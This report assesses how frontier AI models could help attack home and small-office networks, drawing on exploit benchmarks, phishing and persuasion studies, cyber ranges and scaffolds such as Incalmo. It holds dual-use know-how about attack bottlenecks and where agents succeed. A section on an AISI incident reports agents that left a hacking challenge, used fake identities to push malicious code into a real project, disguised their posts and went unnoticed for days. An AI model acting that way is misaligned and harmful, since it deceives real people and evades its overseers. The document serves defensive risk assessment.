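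The steps in a real break-in aren't independent. Suppose an attack needs two conditions, each of which holds in half of all homes. If they are unrelated, both hold in a quarter of homes, but if they always occur together, both hold in half. A family that never updates its camera is probably also less likely to have changed the factory password or removed an old port forwarding rule, so weaknesses tend to occur together. Multiplying averages therefore understates the risk to neglected homes and overstates it for well-kept ones.

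### What people have managed: the SOHO Smashup

Pwn2Own has had a category, the SOHO Smashup (for "small office/home office"), that tests much of this chain on real equipment. Contestants must exploit a router from its internet side, then use it to take control of a second device on the local network (Keuper and Alkemade, 2025, *From WAN to NAS*). This makes the contest a good human benchmark for an attack on a small office.

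Daan Keuper and Thijs Alkemade entered in 2024. They started with a QNAP router and increased its attack surface (the parts an outsider can send data to) step by step until they found a reliable way to take control of it. From the router they moved on to a TrueNAS storage system, which was a new problem because it runs another maker's software. They had zero-day exploits for the whole chain.

The 2025 winners, Bongeun Koo and Evangelos Daravigkas, broke into a QNAP Qhora-322 router and then a QNAP TS-453E storage device. They used eight bugs, including multiple injections, and earned $100,000, Childs reports. Other contestants that day took over single devices with fewer bugs: one for an HP printer, two for a Synology storage device and three for a Home Assistant smart-home hub. The extra bugs in the winning chain give only a rough idea of the work involved in getting from the internet to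 a device behind the router.

Two days later, another pair tried to hack the same model of storage device but couldn't get their exploit working in the time allowed. Their failure isn't evidence that the device was secure, because that model had already been hacked once that week.

The contest's rules require much the same things as a real break-in. At Pwn2Own 2026, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative required contestants to attack fully updated products in their default settings. An exploit had to work without a login or bypass it, and the whole attack had to run from one command without further input. Contestants had three attempts of ten minutes each. The preparation can take weeks, but the result is an automated tool that could work against other devices of the same model and version until their owners install the maker's fix.

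Even well-prepared attacks can fail. OpenNET's *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов* (2026) reports seven failures at the Berlin contest in May 2026, all because the teams ran out of time. At the Irish contest that October, teams succeeded against 51 of 63 targets, according to Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026). That is a success rate of about 80% for experts who chose their targets and had time to practise, whereas an attacker who picks a house first has to deal with whatever router is in it.

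Trend Micro spoke with the teams in Berlin and found that most had used AI agents to examine targets, find vulnerabilities and develop exploits. Only a few had worked entirely without AI. The winners were experienced people who used agents as tools, so their results don't show what an agent could do alone.

The contest also can't show whether AI has made the router-to-storage chain easier. Childs (2026) announced in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that the organisers had dropped most consumer devices, and none of the seven remaining categories covered routers or the SOHO Smashup. After an overwhelming number of registrations for Berlin, the organisers also capped entries at 80 and mostly restricted them to people who had already earned at least $15,000 from the programme. AI may have contributed to the rush, but Childs doesn't give a cause.

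The contest still included a few household products. On the first day in Ireland, one team chained seven zero-days to take over the newest Philips Hue hub, and another used two to take over a Sonos speaker, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Over the whole event, contestants revealed 98 flaws and earned $1,262,000, according to Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen*. They broke into well-maintained products too, succeeding in three of four attempts on the Pixel 10 and all seven on Samsung's Galaxy S26. But for a remote attack on a phone, the rules required contestants either to get the phone to open a web page or to use a radio link such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A stranger on the other side of the world would be out of radio range and would normally need somebody in the family to open that page.

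### How well models exploit known flaws

Two tests published in May 2026 measured how well AI agents handle the middle stage of an attack, turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Both ran the agents against software in sealed environments.

Wang and colleagues assembled 898 known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent received the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours to gain the ability to run unauthorised code and fetch a secret value as proof. An AI judge then checked that the agent had used the intended flaw. In the main runs, the developers' safeguards were off, and so were standard defences such as the shuffling of memory positions.

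Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not available to the public, succeeded on 157 of the 898, or 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120. The researchers then turned on the standard defences and reran the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21, so defences that have been common for years stopped most of the exploits but not all.

These totals leave out some successes that would count for a real attacker. Mythos Preview obtained the secret value in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, through a flaw other than the assigned one. In some of these tasks, the agent judged the assigned flaw unusable and looked for another, which is the right response to a structural failure. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

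The researchers let two models run for six hours, and the extra time helped only one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within half an hour, at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after two hours. In the earlier formula, *p* appears to be close to zero for Opus 4.6 on the harder tasks, and extra tries can't make up for that.

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $260 per successful exploit with defences off, counting the failed attempts. That is very little compared with the prizes at Pwn2Own. An ordinary customer would have got much less for the money, because OpenAI's default safety filters blocked every GPT-5.5 attempt that used the standard instructions.

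*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) examined a smaller set of flaws in more detail. It tested nine models on 41 flaws in the browser engine V8, with the engine's defences on. The models received the maker's patch, which shows where the flaw was, but no input that triggered it. They could earn credit for 16 achievements on the way to full control. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in a run, and kept its best results from the three.

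All nine models reached the flawed code on nearly every task, but they succeeded less often at each later stage. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws. It gained some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such damage, on 35, got beyond the sandbox on 21, and ran its own code on 18. GPT-5.5 triggered 27, gained some control of memory inside the sandbox on 13, got beyond it on 2, and never ran its own code. A report that both models "found and triggered" most of the flaws would be accurate, but it would omit whether they could run their own code, which matters most to someone trying to break in.

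| Model | ExploitGym, defences off (of 898) | ExploitGym, solved tasks rerun with defences on | ExploitBench, ran its own code (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 reached the top level of ExploitBench once, when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool instead of the researchers' plain scaffold. The tool cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10 but added only that one success. Mythos Preview got its 18 successes with the plain scaffold. This is some evidence, at least for this kind of work, against Schneier's view that a sophisticated scaffold can help smaller models match the best ones. However, OpenAI's tool is for general programming, and a scaffold made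 for hacking might do more.

Even on the 18 flaws it fully exploited, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two runs out of three, so an attacker who could make a few attempts would do better than the single-run rate suggests. Of the eight publicly available models, four rarely got from triggering a flaw to controlling memory inside the sandbox. The other four did so more often but almost never got beyond the sandbox. The models got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left, so Lee and Brumley conclude that limited reasoning explains these failures better than a limit on turns.

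The grader also detected a mistake that would make an attack on a real device fail. Agents submitted 429 files containing fixed memory addresses, which may have been correct when the agent looked them up. The grader shuffled memory between rounds, so the attempts that depended on those addresses failed.

With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench (18 of 41) but only 9% of those in ExploitGym (17 of 185). ExploitBench gave the model the patch and three runs at each flaw, whereas ExploitGym withheld the patch and allowed one run. The flaws also came from different sources, and those in ExploitGym included crashes found by automated tools, which are often harder to exploit. Neither percentage is therefore a general rate at which the model turns flaws into exploits. Stronger models have come out since May, so both percentages are probably too low for the best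 systems at the end of 2026.

### From a browser engine to a front-door camera

In some ways, a cheap camera is an easier target than anything in these tests. V8 is among the most carefully defended software in everyday use, while many inexpensive devices lack standard protections, so the results with defences turned off may be a better guide to how a model would do against such devices. Many device flaws are also command injections, which don't require the memory manipulation that these tests measured, and the television boxes that Kimwolf infected required no exploit.

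In other ways the camera is harder to attack than the test targets. Agents in both tests had the source code and a copy of the target to experiment on, and Wang and colleagues let them reset the target after a crash. The agents also knew that the version they were attacking had the flaw, and they had a way to reach it. An attacker on the internet has to find out whether the flaw is present and reachable on a camera they can't see. Company servers are closer to the test conditions because many run standard software that anyone can download and practise on, and they have to accept connections from strangers.

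The tests also leave out some of what a real break-in requires. Lee and Brumley did not grade whether an exploit would work when the attacker is unsure of the exact software version, or whether the attacker could avoid detection and keep access afterwards. They warn against treating their scores as a rate of real attacks. Wang and colleagues left out Windows, iOS and Android, which run many of the laptops and phones where families keep private files.

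In a home, the closest equivalent to these tests is probably a router whose maker has published a fix that the family never installed. An attacker can often find the flaw by comparing the old firmware with the new, much as the models worked from the V8 patches, and can buy the same router to practise on. If the flaw is reachable from the internet and needs no login, most of the structural obstacles are gone.

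## What do the people on the network change?

An attacker who can get someone in the family to help doesn't have to break through the router. Suppose a parent receives an email about a school trip and opens the attachment, which is really a program. The program runs on the parent's laptop with the parent's permissions and connects to the attacker's server, so the router lets the attacker's instructions in as replies to that connection. The attacker now has access to the laptop, where the family keeps its tax returns, without having exploited a flaw in any device.

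Email services block many such attachments, and a modern laptop usually warns the parent before it runs an unknown program. Asking for a password is often simpler. The email links to a copy of the family's email login page, the parent types the password there, and the attacker enters it on the real page.

### Reused passwords and the lone administrator

Some attackers never need to contact the family. Suppose the parent used one password for both the family email and a gardening forum, and a thief copied the forum's password list years ago. Anyone with the list can try each address and password at the big email services. Simple scripts already do this, so a frontier model adds little to the basic method. A model might help if the parent has since changed the password slightly, because it can guess likely variations. Shankar's agents got into five accounts, two of them by guessing.

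In a small office, the owner may set up everyone's email, pay the suppliers and hold the administrator password for every system. An attacker who deceives this owner gets administrator rights immediately, whereas an attacker who deceives a clerk at a large company must still find a way to get them. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the British government survey cited earlier, 73% of businesses said they restricted administrator rights. Restricting them helps less in a firm of three, where the person who keeps them probably also opens the invoices.

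Accounts are often a better target than devices. An email login page is open to the whole internet, so the attacker doesn't have to find a gap in the household's router or learn which camera it owns. The same method works on every customer of the same email service. As in the small office, the mailbox can give the attacker access to other accounts, and many families keep copies of their documents and photos online. Even the front-door camera has an account with its maker, and anyone who logs in to it can watch the video without touching the camera's firmware. However, big email companies, unlike most cameras, limit password guesses and look for unusual logins.

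### How many people click

The most useful evidence on AI-written phishing comes from TU Braunschweig, a German university with 7,741 employees. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that entered each employee's email address into a search engine, summarised the results in a profile and wrote a matching email. It used small open models and cost about three cents per email. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote personal emails to 100 employees, with seven minutes for each, and other employees received one of two generic messages.

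| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10%) |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 (24%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (4%) |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4%) |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect, because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing. Among people with public profiles, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, in groups of about 100, so personalisation may have added much less. The researcher's lead over the AI is clearer, though with only 99 emails the researcher's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

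People with little public information about them were no safer. The click rate was 12.7% for those with the shortest profiles and significantly lower for those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and drifted from the subject, which made the emails less specific. A more capable model might not have this problem. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

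Before the experiment, the university warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious, which probably reduced clicks. The emails also bypassed the spam filter, but this probably added few clicks, because the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them.

The subject of an email can matter as much as who wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,225 undergraduates in which 37.3% of recipients clicked when the email threatened their course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% across eight conditions. That gap is about as large as the one between personalised and generic emails at Braunschweig, so click rates from different studies are hard to compare.

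Smaller trials provide weaker evidence. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more effective. In an earlier trial with 101 people, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reported click rates of 54% for emails from both AI and human experts, and 12% for ordinary scam emails, but each group had only about 25 people. Braunschweig's much larger sample doesn't support the idea that AI had caught up with a skilled person, at least with small models.

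These rates all count clicks, and a click alone rarely compromises an up-to-date laptop. For a click to be enough, the attacker would need a browser exploit of the kind that nearly all the models failed to build in ExploitBench. Usually the person also has to type a password or run a program, and some people stop at that point. If each of two parents had a 10% chance of clicking, independently of the other, the chance that at least one would click would be 19%. The chance that the attacker then gets into an account is lower, but these studies didn't measure how much lower.

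### When the attacker can hold a conversation

*PiMRef* (2025) reports that when researchers replied to phishing emails as cautious recipients who wanted more information, the senders seldom responded. A parent who replies to a phishing email about a school trip to ask which trip it is may therefore get no answer. An AI agent could answer as many questions as the parent asks, at almost no cost.

There is some evidence that models are good at this. In a seven-day study in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted with partners without knowing that some were AI. They trusted the AI more than the human operators, and 46% did a task the AI set them, compared with 18% for the humans. The paper is about romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks building trust before asking for money.

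The largest study in this area is about persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI changed people's views on political issues more than any group of humans did, including elite debaters, whom it beat by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

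This doesn't show that AI is three times as good at fraud, because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation and were deciding what to do with a pound the researchers had just given them. Nobody asked them for a password, a bank transfer or their savings. A request to donate to a well-known charity also arouses less suspicion than a stranger's request for a login code. AI's advantage came largely from the speed and length of its messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. A scammer posing as a bank in a short text message would have little room to use that advantage.

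The paper does suggest that fraud could work, because participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones and both were about equally persuasive. It also notes that a persuasive AI still has to reach its target and hold their attention, which is harder when they aren't being paid to stay.

### What small businesses report

DSIT surveyed 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025, including 1,154 micro businesses and 507 small ones. After phishing, the most common incident was impersonation of the business or its staff, which 12% of all businesses reported. Businesses also reported malicious software (7%), hacking or attempted hacking of a bank account (3%), and takeover or attempted takeover of a website, social media or email account (2%). Only 1% reported that outsiders had got into their files or networks.

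These figures are consistent with attackers targeting people and accounts more than networks, but they include failed attempts and leave out anything the businesses didn't notice. A business can easily spot a fake invoice afterwards but may see no sign of an intruder on its office storage. DSIT suggests that smaller firms may report fewer breaches partly because they monitor less.

In the previous year, 17% of micro businesses and 24% of small ones were victims of incidents that met the official definition of a crime. Only 3% of all businesses suffered a cyber crime other than phishing, and 3% suffered fraud that followed a breach. The median cost of the most disruptive incident was zero for all businesses, and the 95th percentile for micro and small businesses was £4,000. Most attacks on small firms therefore fail or do little damage, though a few are expensive.

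### People who refuse, notice or switch things off

People can also stop an attack that would otherwise work. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked a phishing link in Heiding and Lermen's study told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. The scammer had already deceived him, but the scam failed because the payment needed approval from outside his home.

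In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive people, and one person refused to go along with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described the case in its *Incident Report* in August. According to the report, AISI had given seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the developers' filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the challenge and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

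In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It also tried to get other people to run malicious files. One person was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

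The agent was in contact with people from the start and, as far as AISI could establish, compromised none of them. But software maintainers routinely review strangers' code, so they are much better prepared for deception than a parent reading about a school trip. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. It also cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. The incident shows that a model can plan and attempt this kind of deception unprompted, but does not establish how often it would succeed.

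Families can also interrupt an attack by accident, for example by closing a laptop, unplugging a camera during a holiday or restarting the router because a film keeps stopping. Some malicious software exists only in a device's working memory, so a restart removes it, although the attacker can return if the security flaw is still there. People also notice obvious changes, such as a camera that turns by itself or, in the Ecovacs case, a vacuum that shouts at them, but a quiet intruder is much harder to notice.

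### Nobody reads the router's log

Many routers keep a log of connections and failed logins, but hardly any families read it. In DSIT's survey, only 30% of businesses monitored their users' activity. A company with a security team may notice and block an attacker after a few clumsy attempts, while the same attempts against a home camera may go unnoticed for months.

The earlier formula for repeated tries assumed that nobody intervenes. Suppose the route is open, each try works with probability *p*, and somebody notices each failed try with probability *d* and shuts the attacker out. The probability that the attacker gets in first is

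*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p* = 5%) and nobody is watching, an attacker who can keep trying will almost certainly get in. If somebody notices 5% of the failures, and the attack ends the first time they notice one, the attacker's chance falls to 51%. If they notice 20%, it falls to 21%. The ability to repeat attempts with little effort is one of an AI agent's main advantages, and a home does little to limit it.

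Monitoring doesn't always work quickly. AISI's security team noticed its agents on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. If agents can go unnoticed for up to three days at an institute that tests them, a household that never checks its network has little chance of catching a careful one. The household's bank and email provider are more likely to notice something, but only once the attacker uses an account.

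### Why tests rarely include real people

A realistic test would deceive a family without warning, in their own home, and see whether they gave up their passwords. That could frighten or embarrass them and would expose private information. It could also be a crime, because Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, like similar laws elsewhere, forbids accessing computers without permission. A homeowner can give permission for their own laptop, but not for a guest's phone or the camera maker's servers.

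Researchers therefore run milder tests. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people other than the targets how suspicious its emails looked, because the researchers decided that sending them to the targets would raise substantial ethical concerns. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in scam calls, volunteers who knew the study's purpose heard only the opening of each call, and the recordings asked for no personal details. At Braunschweig, staff could not opt out of the training, but the administration and the personnel council insisted on a warning, and the researchers read every email first and removed four.

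Warnings probably make people more careful, so studies that warn their participants are likely to understate how many people would click. Ratings of how suspicious an email looks don't predict behaviour well enough to show whether they overstate or understate clicking. Tests on simulated networks usually leave people out, which removes both the easiest way in and anyone who might notice the attacker. For homes, removing the easiest way in probably matters more, because so few people are watching the network. Such a test would then underestimate an attacker who can send the family a message, though it might overestimate one who relies on easily noticed attempts to break into devices.

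### Which habits block which step

Most of the protection against these attacks belongs to the accounts, so it works even in a house with a neglected router.

| Habit | What it prevents | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A unique password for each account, kept in a password manager | Using an old leak to log in elsewhere | Trick someone into typing the current password |
| A code from a phone as well as the password | Logging in with a stolen password alone | Ask for the code on the same fake page and use it immediately |
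| A passkey instead of a password | Collecting a usable login on a fake page | Take over a laptop that is already logged in, or abuse a weak recovery process |
| Confirming payment requests through a second channel | Turning a fake or hijacked email into a payment | Read the mailbox and steal documents |
| A separate account for administration | Gaining control of every office system through one everyday login | Reach whatever the deceived person can normally use |

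A passkey is a cryptographic key, stored on a phone or computer or in a password manager, that works only with the website the owner created it for. The parent's device finds no matching passkey on a copy of the email login page, however convincing the copy looks. This protection can fail if the account still accepts the old password. DSIT found that 43% of micro businesses, the smallest firms, required two-step login, up from 35% a year earlier.

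For payments, the second channel must be one the attacker didn't supply. If an email from a supplier gives new bank details, the office should call the number it already has on file, because the number in the email may reach the attacker, who may use a synthetic voice. This check works even when the email is perfect, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the fake.

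## How do tests try to measure a whole attack?

A complete test of an attack on the family would give a model only their public internet address and check whether it could read the tax returns on the laptop. Most tests cover only part of that route, because a partial test is cheaper to build and easier to score. Their results still help us judge the risk to homes, as long as we know which part each test covered.

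### From puzzles to live networks

The table lists the main kinds of test, from the least realistic to the most.

| Kind of test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What it leaves out of an attack on a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | A self-contained hacking puzzle with a known solution | Finding a secret string, the flag | Finding a target, getting past the router, moving between devices |
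| Single-skill task | A hard problem in one field, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does | Solving that problem | Every step before and after it |
| Exploit-building task | A known flaw, often with source code and a copy to practise on | Running unauthorised code | Whether this house has the flaw and the attacker can reach it |
| Cyber range | A simulated network built for practising or testing attacks | Reaching a goal such as a protected database, often with credit for partial progress | Home routers and gadgets, and usually people |
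| Unmodified real system | A real product or service, or a faithful copy, with no planted flaws | Finding a flaw worth fixing, or taking control | The rest of the house |
| Authorised test on a live network | Permission to attack a working network within agreed limits | Flaws that the testers can confirm | Deceiving people, and usually the theft itself |

Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions. On Cybench, a widely used public set, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Irregular tests models for AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* reports more recent scores of practically 100%, so Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Solutions to public puzzles may also be in a model's training data, which would let the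 model reproduce an answer without working it out.

To avoid this, Irregular keeps its own single-skill tasks private. On the hardest tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular averaged the results over several models and changed the scaffolds during that period, so the jump can't be credited to better models alone.

Cyber ranges test many steps of an attack in sequence. AISI has used one called The Last Ones, in which the model must steal data from an internal database on a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, with five separate runs and budgets of up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). But AISI says its ranges test what a model can do once it has access to a network. Getting that access may be the hardest part of attacking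 a home network.

Some newer tests add obstacles that ordinary ranges lack. *PACEbench* includes chains of flaws and defended targets as well as single flaws. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes private scenarios with simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker.

Tests on unmodified systems avoid the problem of planted flaws. AISI ran several frontier models against a staging copy of one of its own systems, with the same defences as the live version, and every model found something worth patching. Such flaws may still fall far short of giving an attacker control of the system, though. An equivalent test for a home network would use an unmodified, shop-bought router.

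Authorised tests on live networks come closest to a real attack. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, came second overall with nine valid vulnerabilities. The score added up the difficulty and seriousness of each participant's findings, so nobody had to carry an attack through to a final goal. The professionals had student accounts from the start, and an IT staff member watched the network during the agents' runs to catch problems. The study is good evidence that agents can find real flaws in a large working network, but weak evidence on whether they could get in from outside or stay hidden.

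### What the scores count

Suppose an attack on the family has ten steps, and two models each try it ten times. Model A completes the attack once and gets stuck after eight steps in the other nine runs. Model B completes it five times and gets stuck after two steps in the other five.

| | Average steps completed | Full-solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (9 × 8 + 1 × 10) ÷ 10 = 8.2 | 1 in 10, or 10% |
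| Model B | (5 × 2 + 5 × 10) ÷ 10 = 6 | 5 in 10, or 50% |

The full-solve rate is the share of attempts in which the model reaches the final goal. Model A has the higher average, but Model B reads the tax returns five times as often. The average also depends on how the designer divides the attack into steps. If each device the model identified counted as a separate step, both averages would rise, though neither model would be more dangerous.

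Where the runs fail also matters. Model A nearly always stops at the ninth step, which suggests that it can't do that step reliably. A criminal who can do it by hand might still prefer Model A. Model B's failures look more like bad luck, so its user could succeed by trying again.

Many tests use only a few runs because long runs are expensive. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail five runs in a row about one time in six, so a score of zero out of five doesn't prove that the model can't carry out the attack.

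Scores also depend on the token limit. AISI ran its ranges with a limit of 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A score at one limit therefore understates what an attacker who could pay for more tokens could do. A graph of success against tokens used is more useful because it shows whether the model has stopped making progress.

Cost is one rough way to compare an agent with human labour. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, while Lin and colleagues put the cost of a professional at $60 an hour. Hourly rates leave out how much each gets done. Somebody also has to check the agent's claims, because 18% of the submissions from the best version of ARTEMIS were invalid. Cost per completed attack is a better measure. If one attempt costs $20 and 10% of attempts complete the whole attack, each success costs about $200.

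Some testers also estimate how long the same work would take a human expert. This gives an idea of how much skilled labour a model could replace, but it is a poor guide to what the model will find difficult. For example, physically opening a camera would stop a model but reading a router's firmware would not, even though the firmware takes a person far longer.

### Which step costs the attacker most?

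Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, proposed a way to choose what to test. They work at Google DeepMind, and their idea is that AI changes the threat most where it makes an expensive part of an attack cheap. The method has four stages:

1. Collect typical attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven kinds of attack, from phishing to zero-days.
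2. Divide each attack into phases and look for the bottlenecks, the phases that cost the attacker most.
3. Build tests for the skills that those phases require.
4. Estimate how much cheaper the model would make each phase.

To check the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. They assumed the attacker had the skills of a median Google security expert and no AI tools. The researchers converted days of work into money at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

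Weaponisation (building the exploit or malicious program) was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance (finding out about the target) was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%. Installing the program on the victim's machine took only about 3%. When weaponisation was a bottleneck, it cost an average of $206,700, or about five months of the expert's pay.

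Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private capture-the-flag tasks, and it solved 11. The model is long out of date and was limited to 30 commands per task, so the total is now of historical interest. But the breakdown shows why separate scores are useful. The model succeeded on 40% of the tests of staying hidden and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, which the overall score doesn't show.

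Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a related argument against measuring only whether a model can complete an intrusion without human help, a focus it calls an "autonomy-first bias". A model might fail every complete attack and still do the hardest step in an afternoon, leaving a person of modest skill to do the rest. Its full-solve rate would be zero, even though it had made the attack much easier. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the DeepMind framework, which also examines the resources each phase requires.

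Irregular's own scoring system treats the hardest step as decisive. It rates each step by the level of human skill required, usually from 0 to 10, and combines the ratings of *n* steps as

ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (*n* − 1))

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the ratings. An attack with one step rated 8 and three rated 3 scores 8.02, barely more than the hardest step alone. Irregular then adds up to two points for the difficulty of planning and coordinating the whole operation. That upper limit is its best current estimate, so the formula expresses a judgement about what makes attacks difficult and doesn't test it.

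Scores for single steps can mislead too, because models differ more on whole scenarios than on single tasks. When Irregular introduced its scenario tests, no model had solved any of them, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. That is no longer true. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on limited tasks, but the other three did better on the scenarios, and GLM-5.2 solved none.

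The DeepMind survey used attacks with exceptionally high impact, and an attack on the family's camera would divide the effort differently. Getting into a camera that still has its factory password doesn't take five months, and it may take less time than learning which camera the family owns. A cost estimate also assumes that an attacker with enough time or money can overcome every obstacle, which isn't true of a router that discards every request.

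Irregular's argument applies well to small offices. Its example is a 50-person software company that is fairly safe from expert attackers, mainly because they have more valuable targets. Households have had the same protection, since one family's tax returns are hardly worth months of expert work. If a model can do that work for a few hundred dollars, the protection weakens even if a person still directs the attack.

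But autonomy matters more for homes than Irregular's argument suggests. A criminal can afford to supervise an attack on a large company for weeks, but an hour of skilled supervision costs $60, which may be more than they would make from attacking an ordinary home. Someone attacking thousands of houses therefore needs a model that can finish by itself, while someone who wants to get into one chosen house could make good use of Model A, which stalls near the end.

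### Incalmo and the effect of the scaffold

A study from early 2025 showed how much results can depend on the software around the model. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, including one that imitated Equifax's at the time of its breach. Without special help, no model completed an attack, and the best result was a single stolen file. Anthropic reports that with a toolkit called Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others.

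Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Incalmo*, a later version of the study. In the logs of the strongest ordinary scaffold, they found that 47% to 90% of its models' commands were irrelevant to the goal. When a model did choose a useful task, it often got the details of the command wrong. Output from earlier commands also filled the model's memory, which probably made it lose track of the plan.

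Incalmo did most of this work for the model. The model chose a general task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary software written by people carried it out. A database recorded what the model had discovered, another program suggested possible routes, and a control server maintained access to the compromised machines. When Singer and colleagues removed the general tasks and made the models choose from a list of smaller actions, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks.

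The later version used 40 networks. With both using Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 and the best ordinary scaffold on 3. Success meant capturing at least one valuable machine or set of data in at least one of five runs. This is a generous criterion, because a system with a 20% chance of success in each run would pass 67% of the time. Stricter criteria give lower counts. Incalmo succeeded in all five runs on 28 networks, and it captured everything of value on 9, even when the captures from all five runs are combined.

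The networks had no active defenders, and Incalmo used only known vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind. The toolkit did much worse on an unfamiliar network. When Lin and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 on their university network, it stalled during the early scanning and found nothing.

The university test also shows that a scaffold can matter on a real network even if it makes no difference on puzzles. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler scaffold called CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent, so testing it only with CyAgent would have badly underestimated the model.

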